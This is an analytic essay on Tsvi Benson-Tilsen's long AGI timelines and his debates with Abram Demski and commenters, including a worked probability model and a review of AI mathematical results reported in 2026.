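# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's case for longer AGI timelines and the strategy he draws from it

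## The claim that AGI needs undiscovered ideas, and the forecast built on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, machine intelligence with the breadth of human intelligence. People who study it disagree about its exact definition and about when it might arrive. A person's AGI timeline is the set of probabilities they assign to its arrival in different periods. Timelines matter most to those who think AGI would bring existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, because the time left determines which precautions are worth starting. Much of their debate takes place on LessWrong, an online forum particularly interested in AI and its dangers. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes the forum as the centre of a community of thinkers known as rationalists.

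In July 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, published *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He argued that AGI probably needs ideas about intelligence that nobody has discovered yet. He thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by about 2075, and he wanted more people to work on plans that take decades to produce results.

### The author and the moment

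According to his Foresight Institute profile, Benson-Tilsen earned a mathematics degree at the University of Chicago, went on leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley, and in June 2017 joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. He had already collaborated on "Logical Induction", a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. His research concerned the foundations of rational agency and alignment, the problem of making a highly capable AI do what its makers intend. Mother Jones (2026) reports that after seven years at MIRI he concluded he was not smart enough to solve that problem, and that he doubts anyone now alive is. Seven years from June 2017 is mid-2024, so he was presumably still at MIRI when he wrote the post.

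Benson-Tilsen describes himself as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". Mother Jones says he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024. Undark calls him a co-founder, and his own fundraising page, Manifund's *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, names Rachel Reid as the other founder. The project promotes genetic engineering that parents could use for their future children, partly in the hope that some of those children will be able to solve alignment. He says the project could fail if AGI arrives before the children can help. In the comments under *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025), he agreed that the case for it means "not being very confident" of AGI within two decades. He therefore has a stake in long timelines, although he published the forecast more than a year before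 he started the project.

The post appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and eight months after ChatGPT. Both are large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from very large amounts of text. The speed of improvement impressed many people on LessWrong. In Benson-Tilsen and Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski, a researcher whom the post thanks for earlier conversations, put GPT-2 (February 2019) at roughly middle-school level in writing, GPT-3 (June 2020) at high-school level and GPT-4 (March 2023) at undergraduate level in every subject. Anyone who extended that trend expected expert-level machines within a few years. The first "reasoning models", which developers train by reward to work through a problem in steps before answering, came out fourteen months after the post.

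### What counts as AGI

Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean something that has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity does. People develop methods for figuring things out, use them to learn a great deal, and apply what they learn to make powerful artifacts that "move many atoms into very specific arrangements". Because the definition covers how the effects come about as well as their size, a system that passes every examination or writes most of the world's software does not qualify on that basis alone.

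He adds that an AI could transform the world without being AGI in this sense. His example is a fairly narrow system that only searches through configurations of atoms and finds a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. He thinks such a system could destroy humanity or rescue it. Someone could therefore accept his forecast and still worry about the next five years, because 2075 is not his estimate of when AI becomes dangerous.

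He later used the term a little differently. In December 2025, in the comments under *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, he described "actual AGI" as general intelligence smarter than humans in every way, including scientific and technological creativity. This looks like a higher bar, since a machine might follow the human route to powerful technology while remaining worse than people at something. Demski wanted to call the chatbots of 2025 AGI and reserve "artificial superintelligence" for the dangerous thing still to come. Benson-Tilsen refused, saying that half of their disagreement was about whether existing systems were generally intelligent at all. Anyone comparing his dates with someone else's should therefore first check that both refer to the same event.

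### Two claims, one of them hedged

The post centers on what Benson-Tilsen calls the "conceptual AGI" view, that humanity will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples are gradient descent (improving a system by many small corrections, each in the direction that reduces its error), recombination, probability distributions, universal computation (the discovery that one machine can run any program), search and world-optimization. In his view, such ideas come largely from a few original thinkers doing what he calls natural philosophy about intelligence, and many come in sequence because each depends on an earlier insight.

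Benson-Tilsen's long forecast also depends on the claim that some of the ideas needed for AGI are still undiscovered. If they were all known, someone could accept the argument so far and still expect AGI next year. He separates the claim about missing ideas from the rest of the argument, and says he holds it "though not super strongly".

Two years later Benson-Tilsen restated the argument in steps, relying less on knowing what is missing. He wrote that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. A given piece of silicon does not implement them by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge, so before looking at the evidence one should think that general intelligence is probably a long way off. He argued that no strong body of evidence shows that we have all or most of the ideas, so we should hold a fairly uninformed view, shifted somewhat towards earlier dates.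 Such a view spreads its probability over many decades.

This version is easier to defend because it requires only that there be no good evidence that we are close. But while spreading probability widely rules out confidence in a 2030 date, it does not by itself favor 2075 over 2050 or 2120, or determine how much probability to put on the next ten years. Those depend on how many ideas are missing and how fast people find them, and Benson-Tilsen says he has almost no idea how many are missing.

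### The numbers of 2023

Benson-Tilsen gave figures under protest, calling them "butt-numbers". He put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10%, and said it would have been lower had he not allowed for his model being wrong. He gave 40 to 45% to the 45 or so years after that. He assigned more probability per year to this later period because the field seems to lack some ideas but might need only a couple of decades to find them, and because researchers seemed "distracted" in 2023. In a comment, he added that a year such as 2037 therefore deserved more probability than 2027, since some of those researchers would turn to the deeper questions if scaling up existing systems stopped producing progress.

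His median was "2075ish". He would have put it later if he had thought an AI winter (a collapse of funding and interest) was more likely, but LLMs already looked able to make a lot of money. He left a long tail after the median because civilization might collapse, AGI might be extremely hard, and there was a very small chance that humanity would agree to hold off on building AGI for a long time.

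The figures are not quite consistent. The two ranges add up to between 43 and 55% by about 2080, so a median of 2075 is possible only if both probabilities are near the top of their ranges. This is a minor fault, since he offered the numbers as guesses, but it means that the difference between 2075 and, say, 2085 is not reliable.

Benson-Tilsen distrusts such numbers for four reasons. Published probabilities contribute to information cascades, in which people adopt one another's estimates and then take the agreement for evidence. They encourage shallow coalitions between people who agree on a date and little else. They hide the reasoning, which is the useful part. And a single probability mixes things the forecaster has thought about with things he has not. His example is how many people will be doing original AGI research in 15 years. That number affects the date, but predicting it is largely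 a social question, and he says he has no idea what it will be.

### A model of waiting for insights

He suggested that one could build a proper model by starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions of different shapes, then stretching the result according to how many people do original AI research over time. He did not build this model, but it is simple enough to try.

Suppose insights arrive at random, each after an average wait of *m* years, and work on one cannot begin until the last is in hand. The total time *T* until the *k*-th insight then follows an Erlang distribution, and the chance that all *k* have arrived within *t* years is

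P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/m) × [1 + t/m + (t/m)²/2! + … + (t/m)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

These numbers are illustrative, not Benson-Tilsen's own. If AGI needs four more insights, arriving one after another with a mean wait of 14.2 years each, the median time to get all four is about 52 years, which from mid-2023 lands on 2075. For the chance of getting all four within 12 years, t/m is 0.845, the bracket is 2.303, and e^(−0.845) is 0.430, which gives about 1%. The chance is this low because four successive waits must fit within the 12 years. A single insight with the same 52-year median would have about a 15% chance of arriving in that time, because only one wait would have to be unusually short.

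| Insights still missing | Mean wait for each | Median | Chance within 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.2 years | 52 years | 1% |
| 3 | 14.2 years | 38 years | 5% |
| 2 | 14.2 years | 24 years | 21% |
| 1 | 14.2 years | 10 years | 57% |
| 4 | 10.7 years | 39 years | 3% |
| 4 | 7.1 years | 26 years | 9% |

In the last two rows, the number of original researchers doubles. If that makes insights come twice as fast, each wait halves to 7.1 years and the median falls to 26. If it shortens each wait by only a quarter, the median falls to 39. Benson-Tilsen's position is closer to the second case, since he thinks extra people can barely speed up work that has to be done in order.

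The illustration uses a mixture because nobody knows how many insights are missing. Benson-Tilsen allowed in the comments that the field might be "very very close", and that one more insight about how to tie things together might be enough to open the floodgates. Giving that case a weight of 5%, and four insights the other 95%, raises the chance of AGI within 12 years from 1% to about 4%, inside his range of 3 to 10%, and moves the median by less than two years. About three quarters of the near-term risk in this model comes from the small chance that the four-insight picture is wrong, which fits his remark about model uncertainty. The model matches his forecast less well for the 45 years after the first 12, where it puts about 55% and he put 40 to 45%. A better version would give some weight to many more insights or much longer waits.

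### Does the hedge fit the forecast?

Nick Tarleton, a LessWrong user, commented in July 2025 that he thought much of the post had held up well. But it seemed to him that Benson-Tilsen had a fairly strong prior on how far current techniques were from AGI, and he could not see where that prior came from. He also found the phrase "not super strongly" hard to reconcile with the numbers, even allowing for the disclaimer on them.

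In the illustration, a 10% chance within 12 years, the top of Benson-Tilsen's range, allows a weight of about 16% on the one-insight case. A 3% chance, the bottom of the range, allows only about 3%. Someone who is 84% sure that several insights are missing might fairly say he doesn't hold the view strongly, but someone who is 97% sure could hardly say that. So the objection seems right about the lower part of the range and much weaker against the upper part.

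Benson-Tilsen replied that his timelines would have been fairly normal 15 years earlier among people worried about existential risk, and shockingly short to most AI researchers. (Tarleton remembered a large conversation in 2010 around the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in which a median of 2040 was fairly typical, but he agreed that people worried about existential risk more broadly had longer timelines.) He suspected that the two of them differed less in their starting points than in how far recent progress had moved them. He pointed to the amount of structure in a mind, which he found odd to expect "by default", and compared the task to building a self-sustaining organism from scratch without copying existing DNA. He also conceded that no one knows, and that AGI could kill everyone the following month. These arguments explain why he starts from a wide spread of dates, but not why he gives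 the first decade as little as 3%.

### His later figures

Benson-Tilsen has given several more probabilities since 2023, mostly in passing. In a comment under the post, he mentioned o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024, as the kind of gain he expected from more computing power before progress levelled off. Later in that thread, he put the probability of AGI by 2045 "in the ballpark of 20%" and doubted that even enormous training runs would produce it without much progress in algorithms.

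In the July 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen thought it less than 4% likely that the work OpenAI and similar companies were then doing would lead to AGI by 2030. When Demski recalled him treating anything above 1% by 2030 as high confidence, he answered that his own figure was "around 1% or .5%", and said he had stated it repeatedly. The two figures are compatible, because the 4% is an upper bound for one route and the 1% is an estimate for AGI by any route. But the 2023 range, spread evenly over its 10 to 15 years, would put between 1.5 and 7.5% before the end of 2030. Either he expects most of the probability for those 10 to 15 years to fall late in the period, as a model of sequential insights would predict, or he had become slightly more sceptical. He would disagree with someone who said 10% by 2030 but might find little to discuss. If they said around 25%, he would expect the two of them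 to be able to trace the cause of their disagreement.

In April 2026 Mother Jones reported his odds as around 20% by 2050, in a loosely worded sentence about AGI turning on humanity. If the figure refers to AGI arriving, it is close to what his 2023 figures imply. Taking the middle of each 2023 range, and spreading the second range's probability evenly over its years, gives about 15% by 2045 and 20% by 2050.

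A reader of the original post later asked whether his timelines were still this long. He answered that his median was "definitely at least after 2035" and that his views had changed little. The reply gives a lower bound on the median and does not replace 2075 with a new date; a 20% chance by 2045 already implies a median later than 2045. He also wrote that some of his earlier statements had been unclear or incoherent because they did not say what they assumed about a pause in AI development. He had meant them to apply if research continues with very roughly its current distribution of labour. The long tail of the 2023 forecast included a small chance that humanity would agree to wait. Removing that chance, as the correction requires, would make the median slightly earlier.

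## The arguments that AGI is near, his answers, and the replies

Much of *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* answers people who expect AGI soon. The fullest reply came two years later from Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue that followed a live debate between the two. Demski agreed with much of the post, and he admitted that his estimate tended to follow whoever he had talked to last. After talking to Benson-Tilsen he expected superintelligence in decades, and after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with short timelines, he expected it in less than ten years.

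By mid-2025 Demski leaned towards short timelines. Because of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, he believed that the leading companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote, had persuaded him that AI didn't need to improve at everything, as long as it kept improving at the skills that speed up AI research. He put the chance of artificial superintelligence by about 2030 at 50 to 60%.

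### More computing power

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the prospects of advanced AI, argued in an interview that the computing power spent on machine learning was growing four times as fast as it had for most of the history of AI. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, but if the amount used now grows by more orders of magnitude each year than it used to, each year brings a higher chance of reaching the required amount.

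Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He thinks one of them, original thinking about intelligence, is growing only a little. Many of the new researchers think alike, and many work on enlarging, applying or varying existing ideas.

Shulman went on to argue that with enough computing power, someone could eventually simulate evolution on a large enough scale to produce AGI. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, included the idea in a 2020 report that *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes as a 169-page attempt to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that this would eventually work, but he expects the first attempts to produce basically nothing, with simulated creatures that get little further than what their designers built in. The designers could simulate the physics in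 more detail, but that takes still more computing power. They could look for shortcuts, but a shortcut may remove a part of the search that mattered. Evolution also took a very long series of steps, each building on the last, and he thinks finding a way to shorten that series would itself be significant conceptual progress.

Benson-Tilsen gives a similar answer to people who cite the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a task. Some people conclude that only computing power matters, but Benson-Tilsen replies that somebody still has to find the general methods.

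One commenter under the post thought evolution supported the opposite view, that researchers might tinker their way to AGI without anyone doing much philosophy. Evolution produced general intelligence in a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres running on about 10 watts, without any theory of what it was making. The commenter argued that human designers are free of many of evolution's constraints and have already made some progress with LLMs using far less search.

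Benson-Tilsen agreed that people will be much faster than evolution, but he objected to calling evolution "brute force". Natural selection acts on whole lives, so it can favor a small genetic change that improves thinking over 20 years as readily as one that improves it over half a second. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small trial runs, so he expects their systems to be very good at what can be practised quickly and much weaker elsewhere. Demski agreed with all of this. The argument explains well how tinkering could produce a lot of progress without producing AGI, but developers have good reason to lengthen the tasks, and the argument doesn't show how much that will help.

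Demski based his own forecast on more than computing power. He expected the largest training runs to grow more than 500-fold between July 2025 and July 2030, but said that if nothing else about AI changed in that time, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance.

### Blockers, bridges and the next idea

Benson-Tilsen often met people who felt that researchers had removed the obstacles between existing systems and AGI, so AGI could arrive at any time. He answers by comparing AGI to a bridge, which holds weight because someone worked out a structure that can, not just because nothing is stopping it.

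Kokotajlo had pointed out that growing things are different, since breeders improve their animals without understanding much about what goes on inside them. Benson-Tilsen replies that breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already filled with working designs, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. If they were recombining and mutating software copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

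A related intuition is that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master chess and Go. This supplies endless data that gets harder as the system improves. Evolution also pits creatures against one another, so researchers may seem to already have the ingredient that produced human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks that the self-play found in evolution, and in children, is a much richer process that happens to have the same name, since a useful example of a category is rarely the most powerful one. This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that the next ingredient will be enough, but it can't show that it won't be, and he doesn't claim that it does.

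In the dialogue, the bridge comparison became part of Benson-Tilsen's stepwise argument for long timelines. Demski accepted that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, though he expected them to be easier to find. He mainly objected to the next step, which concludes that general intelligence is probably a long way off because silicon does not implement those ideas by default. He asked whether the same reasoning would show that bridges are always a long way off, when people who have collected steel beams usually do end up with a bridge. A reader answered that bridges were a long way off at most times when there weren't any, and that the mistake would be to keep arguing this way once there was evidence that people had many of the ideas. Demski replied that starting from so little information makes almost everything in the modern world look improbable, and that one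 would have to take into account intelligent life, the industrial revolution and several decades of computing before applying the argument to AI. Benson-Tilsen then explained that he had been thinking of builders all along, and that even a builder who badly wants a bridge has to understand something about loads and steel.

Demski seems to be right that this step needs another premise. How soon something can be built depends on how quickly people find the missing ideas, and we can't judge that from a heap of steel.

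In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a reply to sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, Scott Alexander estimates how long it would take to make a new breakthrough if AGI needs one. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has gone on for some time will probably go on for about as long again. The transformer, the design on which LLMs run, came out nine years ago, in 2017, so the median wait for a breakthrough as big is nine more years. He puts a 25% chance on a wait of three years or less. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of a wait of about five years or less.

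A simple version of the rule reproduces his figures. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next one arrives within *t* years is

P(T ≤ t) = t / (a + t)

This equals one half when *t* = *a* and one quarter when *t* = *a*/3. The value of *a*/3 is 3 years for the transformer and a little over 5 years for deep learning.

Alexander's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that "AGI needs a new paradigm" means "AGI is decades away", but weaker against Benson-Tilsen, who expects AGI to need several ideas in sequence. By the formula above, with *a* = 9, a single breakthrough has a 36% chance of arriving within five years. If AGI needs two, and the wait for the second starts only after the first arrives and follows the same odds, the chance of getting both within five years is about 8%. Alexander also expects the work that follows a breakthrough to go faster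 than last time, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up, and the companies already have that scale.

During the live debate, Mateusz Bagiński compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming of LLMs that Benson-Tilsen named, but Bagiński asked whether he shouldn't expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that this argument is right about AI safety, where the first problem people miss may kill everyone, but that capabilities researchers can fail, look at what went wrong and try again as often as they like. Bagiński replied that retries show only that researchers will succeed eventually, given enough time and money, while the claim under discussion was a 60% chance by 2030. Bagiński seems correct. Demski's point does remove one reason for pessimism, since researchers can start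 without a complete theory of intelligence, but it does little to show when they will succeed.

### What large language models show

Demski began by arguing that the models had climbed from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate student in about six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from text written by humans. Demski conceded that this defeated his argument as he had first put it.

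He then pointed out that newer training methods raise the limit on what a model can do. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. If it learns from people's ratings of its answers, it can at best produce what people can recognize as good. If it practises on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics with known answers, it is limited by what the computer can check, which may be far beyond what any person can do. This is a good reply for checkable work, but Benson-Tilsen's doubts are mostly about abilities that no quick check measures.

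He holds that an LLM has "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding". Within limits, it can combine its concepts in new ways and draw conclusions from them. But it does not rework them to fit a new context as people do, so it will be unable to follow some analogies that a person could. Further training gives it more concepts, but mostly ones already in the data, and it needs a great many examples to learn them.

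He thinks this is easy to miss because of what he calls a broken inference. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can safely assume that the person will probably recognize the same structure in an unfamiliar setting and has some sense of what would still be true if a definition changed. The same sentences from an LLM do not support that assumption. Developers train LLMs on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by existing examples, and people usually judge one another's understanding by the same kind of task. Demski had similarly noticed that LLMs taught him category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way, though he had not yet tried this with reasoning models.

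Benson-Tilsen then argues that people who saw impressive behavior from LLMs rightly concluded that the systems were more generally intelligent than they had expected, but should also have concluded that the behavior takes less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update. He later illustrated it with search engines. Someone who didn't know how they work might be amazed that a computer could suddenly produce excellent poems after a few keystrokes, and might draw the wrong lesson about what the computer could do next.

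Demski agreed that he had been surprised in this way. He had expected a machine that could converse so well to have much more real understanding. But he also drew a second lesson. Much of the progress had come from making existing systems bigger, so AI may advance through many small steps rather than once-in-a-century insights. This is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's lesson, which weakens the evidence that LLMs are close to AGI. Demski's weakens the case for thinking that the remaining distance requires deep ideas, though neither lesson establishes how large that distance is.

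Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs mostly lack originary concept formation, which means coming to an idea oneself instead of copying it. The idea need not be new to the world. A small child works out what chairs are largely unaided and later attaches the word "chair" to the concept, whereas an LLM gets the concept from what people have written. He doubts that an LLM can also learn the process of discovery from their writing. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas, and nobody can observe most of their own thinking. The text that LLMs learn from is therefore a poor substitute for the stock of working designs that breeders have.

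Demski replied that the models were already slightly creative. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which an LLM saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function during training and could sometimes write the function's code afterwards. Benson-Tilsen thought the model was attaching a label to something it could already represent, which he considered the easy part of learning about chairs. They never agreed on how to interpret the experiment.

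Demski also doubted that dangerous AI needs much creativity. A system that knew everything people have written, and could combine it over many steps of reasoning, might reach a vast number of conclusions that nobody has drawn. He called this the "deductive closure" of human knowledge. A reader objected that, taken literally, this closure includes everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics, and Demski agreed that he should have limited the computation. With that limit, how far a system gets depends on how well it chooses which combinations to try, and choosing well may take some of the creativity that Demski doubted was needed.

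Demski had better evidence on how much data LLMs need. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a human learner meets. Entrants reached about GPT-2's level by adjusting the models' design and training on the same text more times. Benson-Tilsen asked why this mattered, since GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski replied that he used to think LLMs were inherently bad at learning from little data, which would have put even GPT-2's level out of reach. Since the entrants had small budgets, he thought a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. The result is evidence against a fixed limit on sample efficiency, but reaching GPT-4's level was still only a hope. Benson-Tilsen said that sample efficiency was a side issue for him, and that he would be much more alarmed by a model that produced interesting concepts of its own.

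Demski's remaining worry was that "creativity" could come to mean whatever AI can't do yet. He compared this to the "god of the gaps", which credits God with whatever science hasn't explained. Any innovation looks obvious afterwards, so a sceptic can always say that it only applied existing knowledge. Benson-Tilsen admits that he can't precisely define the ability he means, but he resists the demand to do so because people rely every day on judgments they couldn't turn into the terms of a bet. That's a fair point about judgment in general, but his opponents can't tell when he would be wrong unless he also says in advance what would surprise him.

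### AI that speeds up AI research

AI may bring AGI closer without being creative if it can take over enough of the non-creative work in research. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI will help, but he doubts that it will make the research that leads to AGI much more than twice as fast.

In a comment under the 2023 post, he explained why with an example from programming. Suppose a program spends 50% of its time on task A and 25% each on B and C. Cutting A to 1% of the program's original running time leaves 51%, so the program runs 1.96 times as fast. Cutting A again, to 0.1%, raises the figure only to about 2, because B and C still take as long as before. In research, B and C would include thinking of really new ideas. Benson-Tilsen believes that most people never have an idea of the necessary kind, that a lucky person has one, and that ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as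 many. He also thinks the big AI companies are mostly not looking for such ideas, in which case making their work three times as fast would make little difference.

The limit of 2 is correct if AI can take over only half the work. If it can take over 90%, the limit is 10, and at 95% it is 20. Demski in effect replies that the share is very high. He thinks AI research has always had far more ideas than people to implement them. He gave the example of a professor whose design for a thinking machine takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, people could test every idea that nobody has had time to try, and combine good ideas now scattered across thousands of papers. They would also learn sooner which ideas fail, which should help them think of better ones.

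Whether this works depends on how close the untried ideas are to the ones AGI needs. If the needed ideas are already in the literature, or close to something that is, easy implementation could bring AGI very quickly. If nobody has come near them, researchers will soon run out of untried ideas and have to wait for B and C.

### From 60% to 30%

Towards the end of the dialogue, Demski said that the companies had made two major changes to how they trained LLMs, adding training for conversation in 2022 and for reasoning in 2024. At one change every two years, he expected only one or two more before AI became a significant help with research. He also expected the money for bigger training runs to run short in about 2028. An intelligence explosion before 2030 therefore required either that one or two more changes be enough or that scale alone produce it first. Demski was not sure that this was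 plausible, and said he was "down to something like 30%".

Benson-Tilsen still could not see how anyone would get to 30%. He thought a forecast that short required believing both that the field is already close and that the companies are making the right kind of progress, and he said he could not have argued convincingly for either from Demski's side. To predict a date within a few years, he would want to have seen a working demonstration of the core elements, and he suspected that Demski was wavering over whether LLMs were one. He also wondered why, if nobody knows how much is missing, Demski's probability should be high for five years and then fall steeply after 2030. Demski answered that progress would slow when the money for larger runs ran out, and that a failure by then would also be evidence against the whole approach.

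Demski did not understand why Benson-Tilsen believed that something large was missing and would be very hard to find. He also asked why past progress in AI, much of which had come from people trying things and keeping what worked, shouldn't be the best guide to future progress. Benson-Tilsen said his belief rested on a prior expectation that complicated things do not appear just because someone has gathered enough of the ingredients.

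## What he predicted AI would not do, and what AI has done since

Around the turn of 2025, in the comments under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, another user told Benson-Tilsen that he would persuade more people if he named things that AGI could do but that AI would not do soon, in terms someone else could judge. He reluctantly gave three. He did not expect AI to:

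1. come up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
2. do insightful science on its own;
3. perform as well as the LLMs of the time after training on 300 times less data.

He set no deadline, so any of these predictions can fail early but none can yet be finally right.

A 2023 exchange did set a deadline, which passed in July 2026. A commenter took the post to imply that for the next three years language models would produce no new, useful concept that an existing industry or research field widely adopted. Either use by more than 10% of people in the field or a widely cited paper would count. The commenter added that if a model did produce such a concept, the end would be much nearer. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed. He allowed for weak cases in which an LLM "kinda helped" to find a concept, and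 said he would be substantially more alarmed by a model that made concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needed them.

### Why he resists precise tests

Benson-Tilsen expected people to satisfy the wording of any test but miss its point. For example, a small model might match an LLM after seeing very little data, but only because its developers trained it to copy the internal activity of a larger LLM. This result would technically refute his third prediction, even though the larger model had needed all the usual data. He expected that if he objected, people would accuse him of moving the goalposts.

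New concepts can be just as easy to produce. He pointed out that a short program could print many mathematical definitions by filling the blanks in a template with properties from a list, and that some of the definitions would probably be new and useful. But he would have been impressed if an LLM had been the first to arrive at one of the standard notions of curvature.

These examples reflect a distinction between "algebraic" work and concept formation. Algebraic work is, roughly, manipulating the right concepts once someone has them. He expected AI to do "very impressive things" of this kind, but thought it would be much harder for AI to invent many concepts for understanding its material, treat those concepts as new material, and keep inventing from there. He used the distinction in 2025, when a reader of *Do confident short timelines make sense?* brought up AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind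 system in which LLMs propose changes to a program and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones. It had found a way to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of its improvements came from something other than "chewing through" algebraic work. When another reader said he didn't think so, Benson-Tilsen concluded that the system was not very relevant.

Benson-Tilsen withdrew one of his tests. In 2023 he had suggested training an LLM on text that discussed momentum and rotation but never mentioned angular momentum. He said he would be surprised and impressed if the model could then answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples. A commenter later predicted that a reasoning model would notice the relevant quantity once it had seen enough problems in which that quantity was useful. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not surprise him very much either,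 and that his example had been confused. For instance, he could not say whether the experimenters should also remove the cross product, which is now used to define angular momentum but which mathematicians developed long after physicists had studied angular momentum in detail.

He also came to think it plausible that AI would do some "impoverished / partial" originary concept formation (coming to an idea oneself instead of copying it), and so occasionally produce a new concept. This did little to change his overall view. He would still be surprised if AI produced large numbers of concepts as interesting and useful as human ones.

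His critics can fairly say that this makes his view hard to refute. Nobody can measure how algebraic a problem is before AI solves it, and Benson-Tilsen admits he could be wrong about any particular problem. After a success, he can always conclude that the problem was more algebraic than it looked. The concession also means that one or two new concepts no longer count for much. But he stressed quality and rate as early as 2023, so his standard has moved less than it may seem.

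He did accept one precise test. A commenter proposed a system that solves more than 95% of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The system would start from only the axioms of set theory, without having seen human proofs, problems or libraries of theorems. Benson-Tilsen said this would be "really crazy to see" and would probably imply his first item. He would be much less sure if the system solved 25%. His view is therefore refutable, but this test is harder than the predictions it stands in for, and AI trained on human mathematics could change the world without meeting the test's conditions.

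### The mathematics of 2026

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is usually considered an AI sceptic. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts, giving odds of 3 to 1. In January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, he still thought the models could solve problems at about contest level. He told Epoch AI that they were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. By February he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

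In May, an internal OpenAI model solved the first of the year's famous problems by finding a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*.

In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move points by polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if such a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

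OpenAI followed in October with a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

OpenAI also showed that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and that no method can do better (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The best exponent anyone had proved before was 2.371339, in 2024. The new method lowered it by about 0.12, roughly 50 times the total reduction of 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024.

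On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. A particular function has zeros that determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on one vertical line. The problem had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it passed several independent checks. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

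### New ideas, or new uses of old ones?

These results show that AI can solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Benson-Tilsen's first prediction is about concepts, so whether it has held depends on how AI solved these problems.

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) sorted most of the advances up to then into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The solution to Erdős problem 1196 fits the second description well. People who had worked on the problem had all begun with the same few steps. An LLM instead used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics, and reached a proof in less than a page. Jared Lichtman of Stanford, quoted by Physics World, called it a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for an argument so elegant that God would have written it down. The mathematician Terence Tao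 said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that "we have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy", but that its long-term significance was not yet clear. Tao and Lichtman took a new way of thinking from the use of an old formula, which makes the line between combining ideas and having them harder to draw than Benson-Tilsen's distinction suggests.

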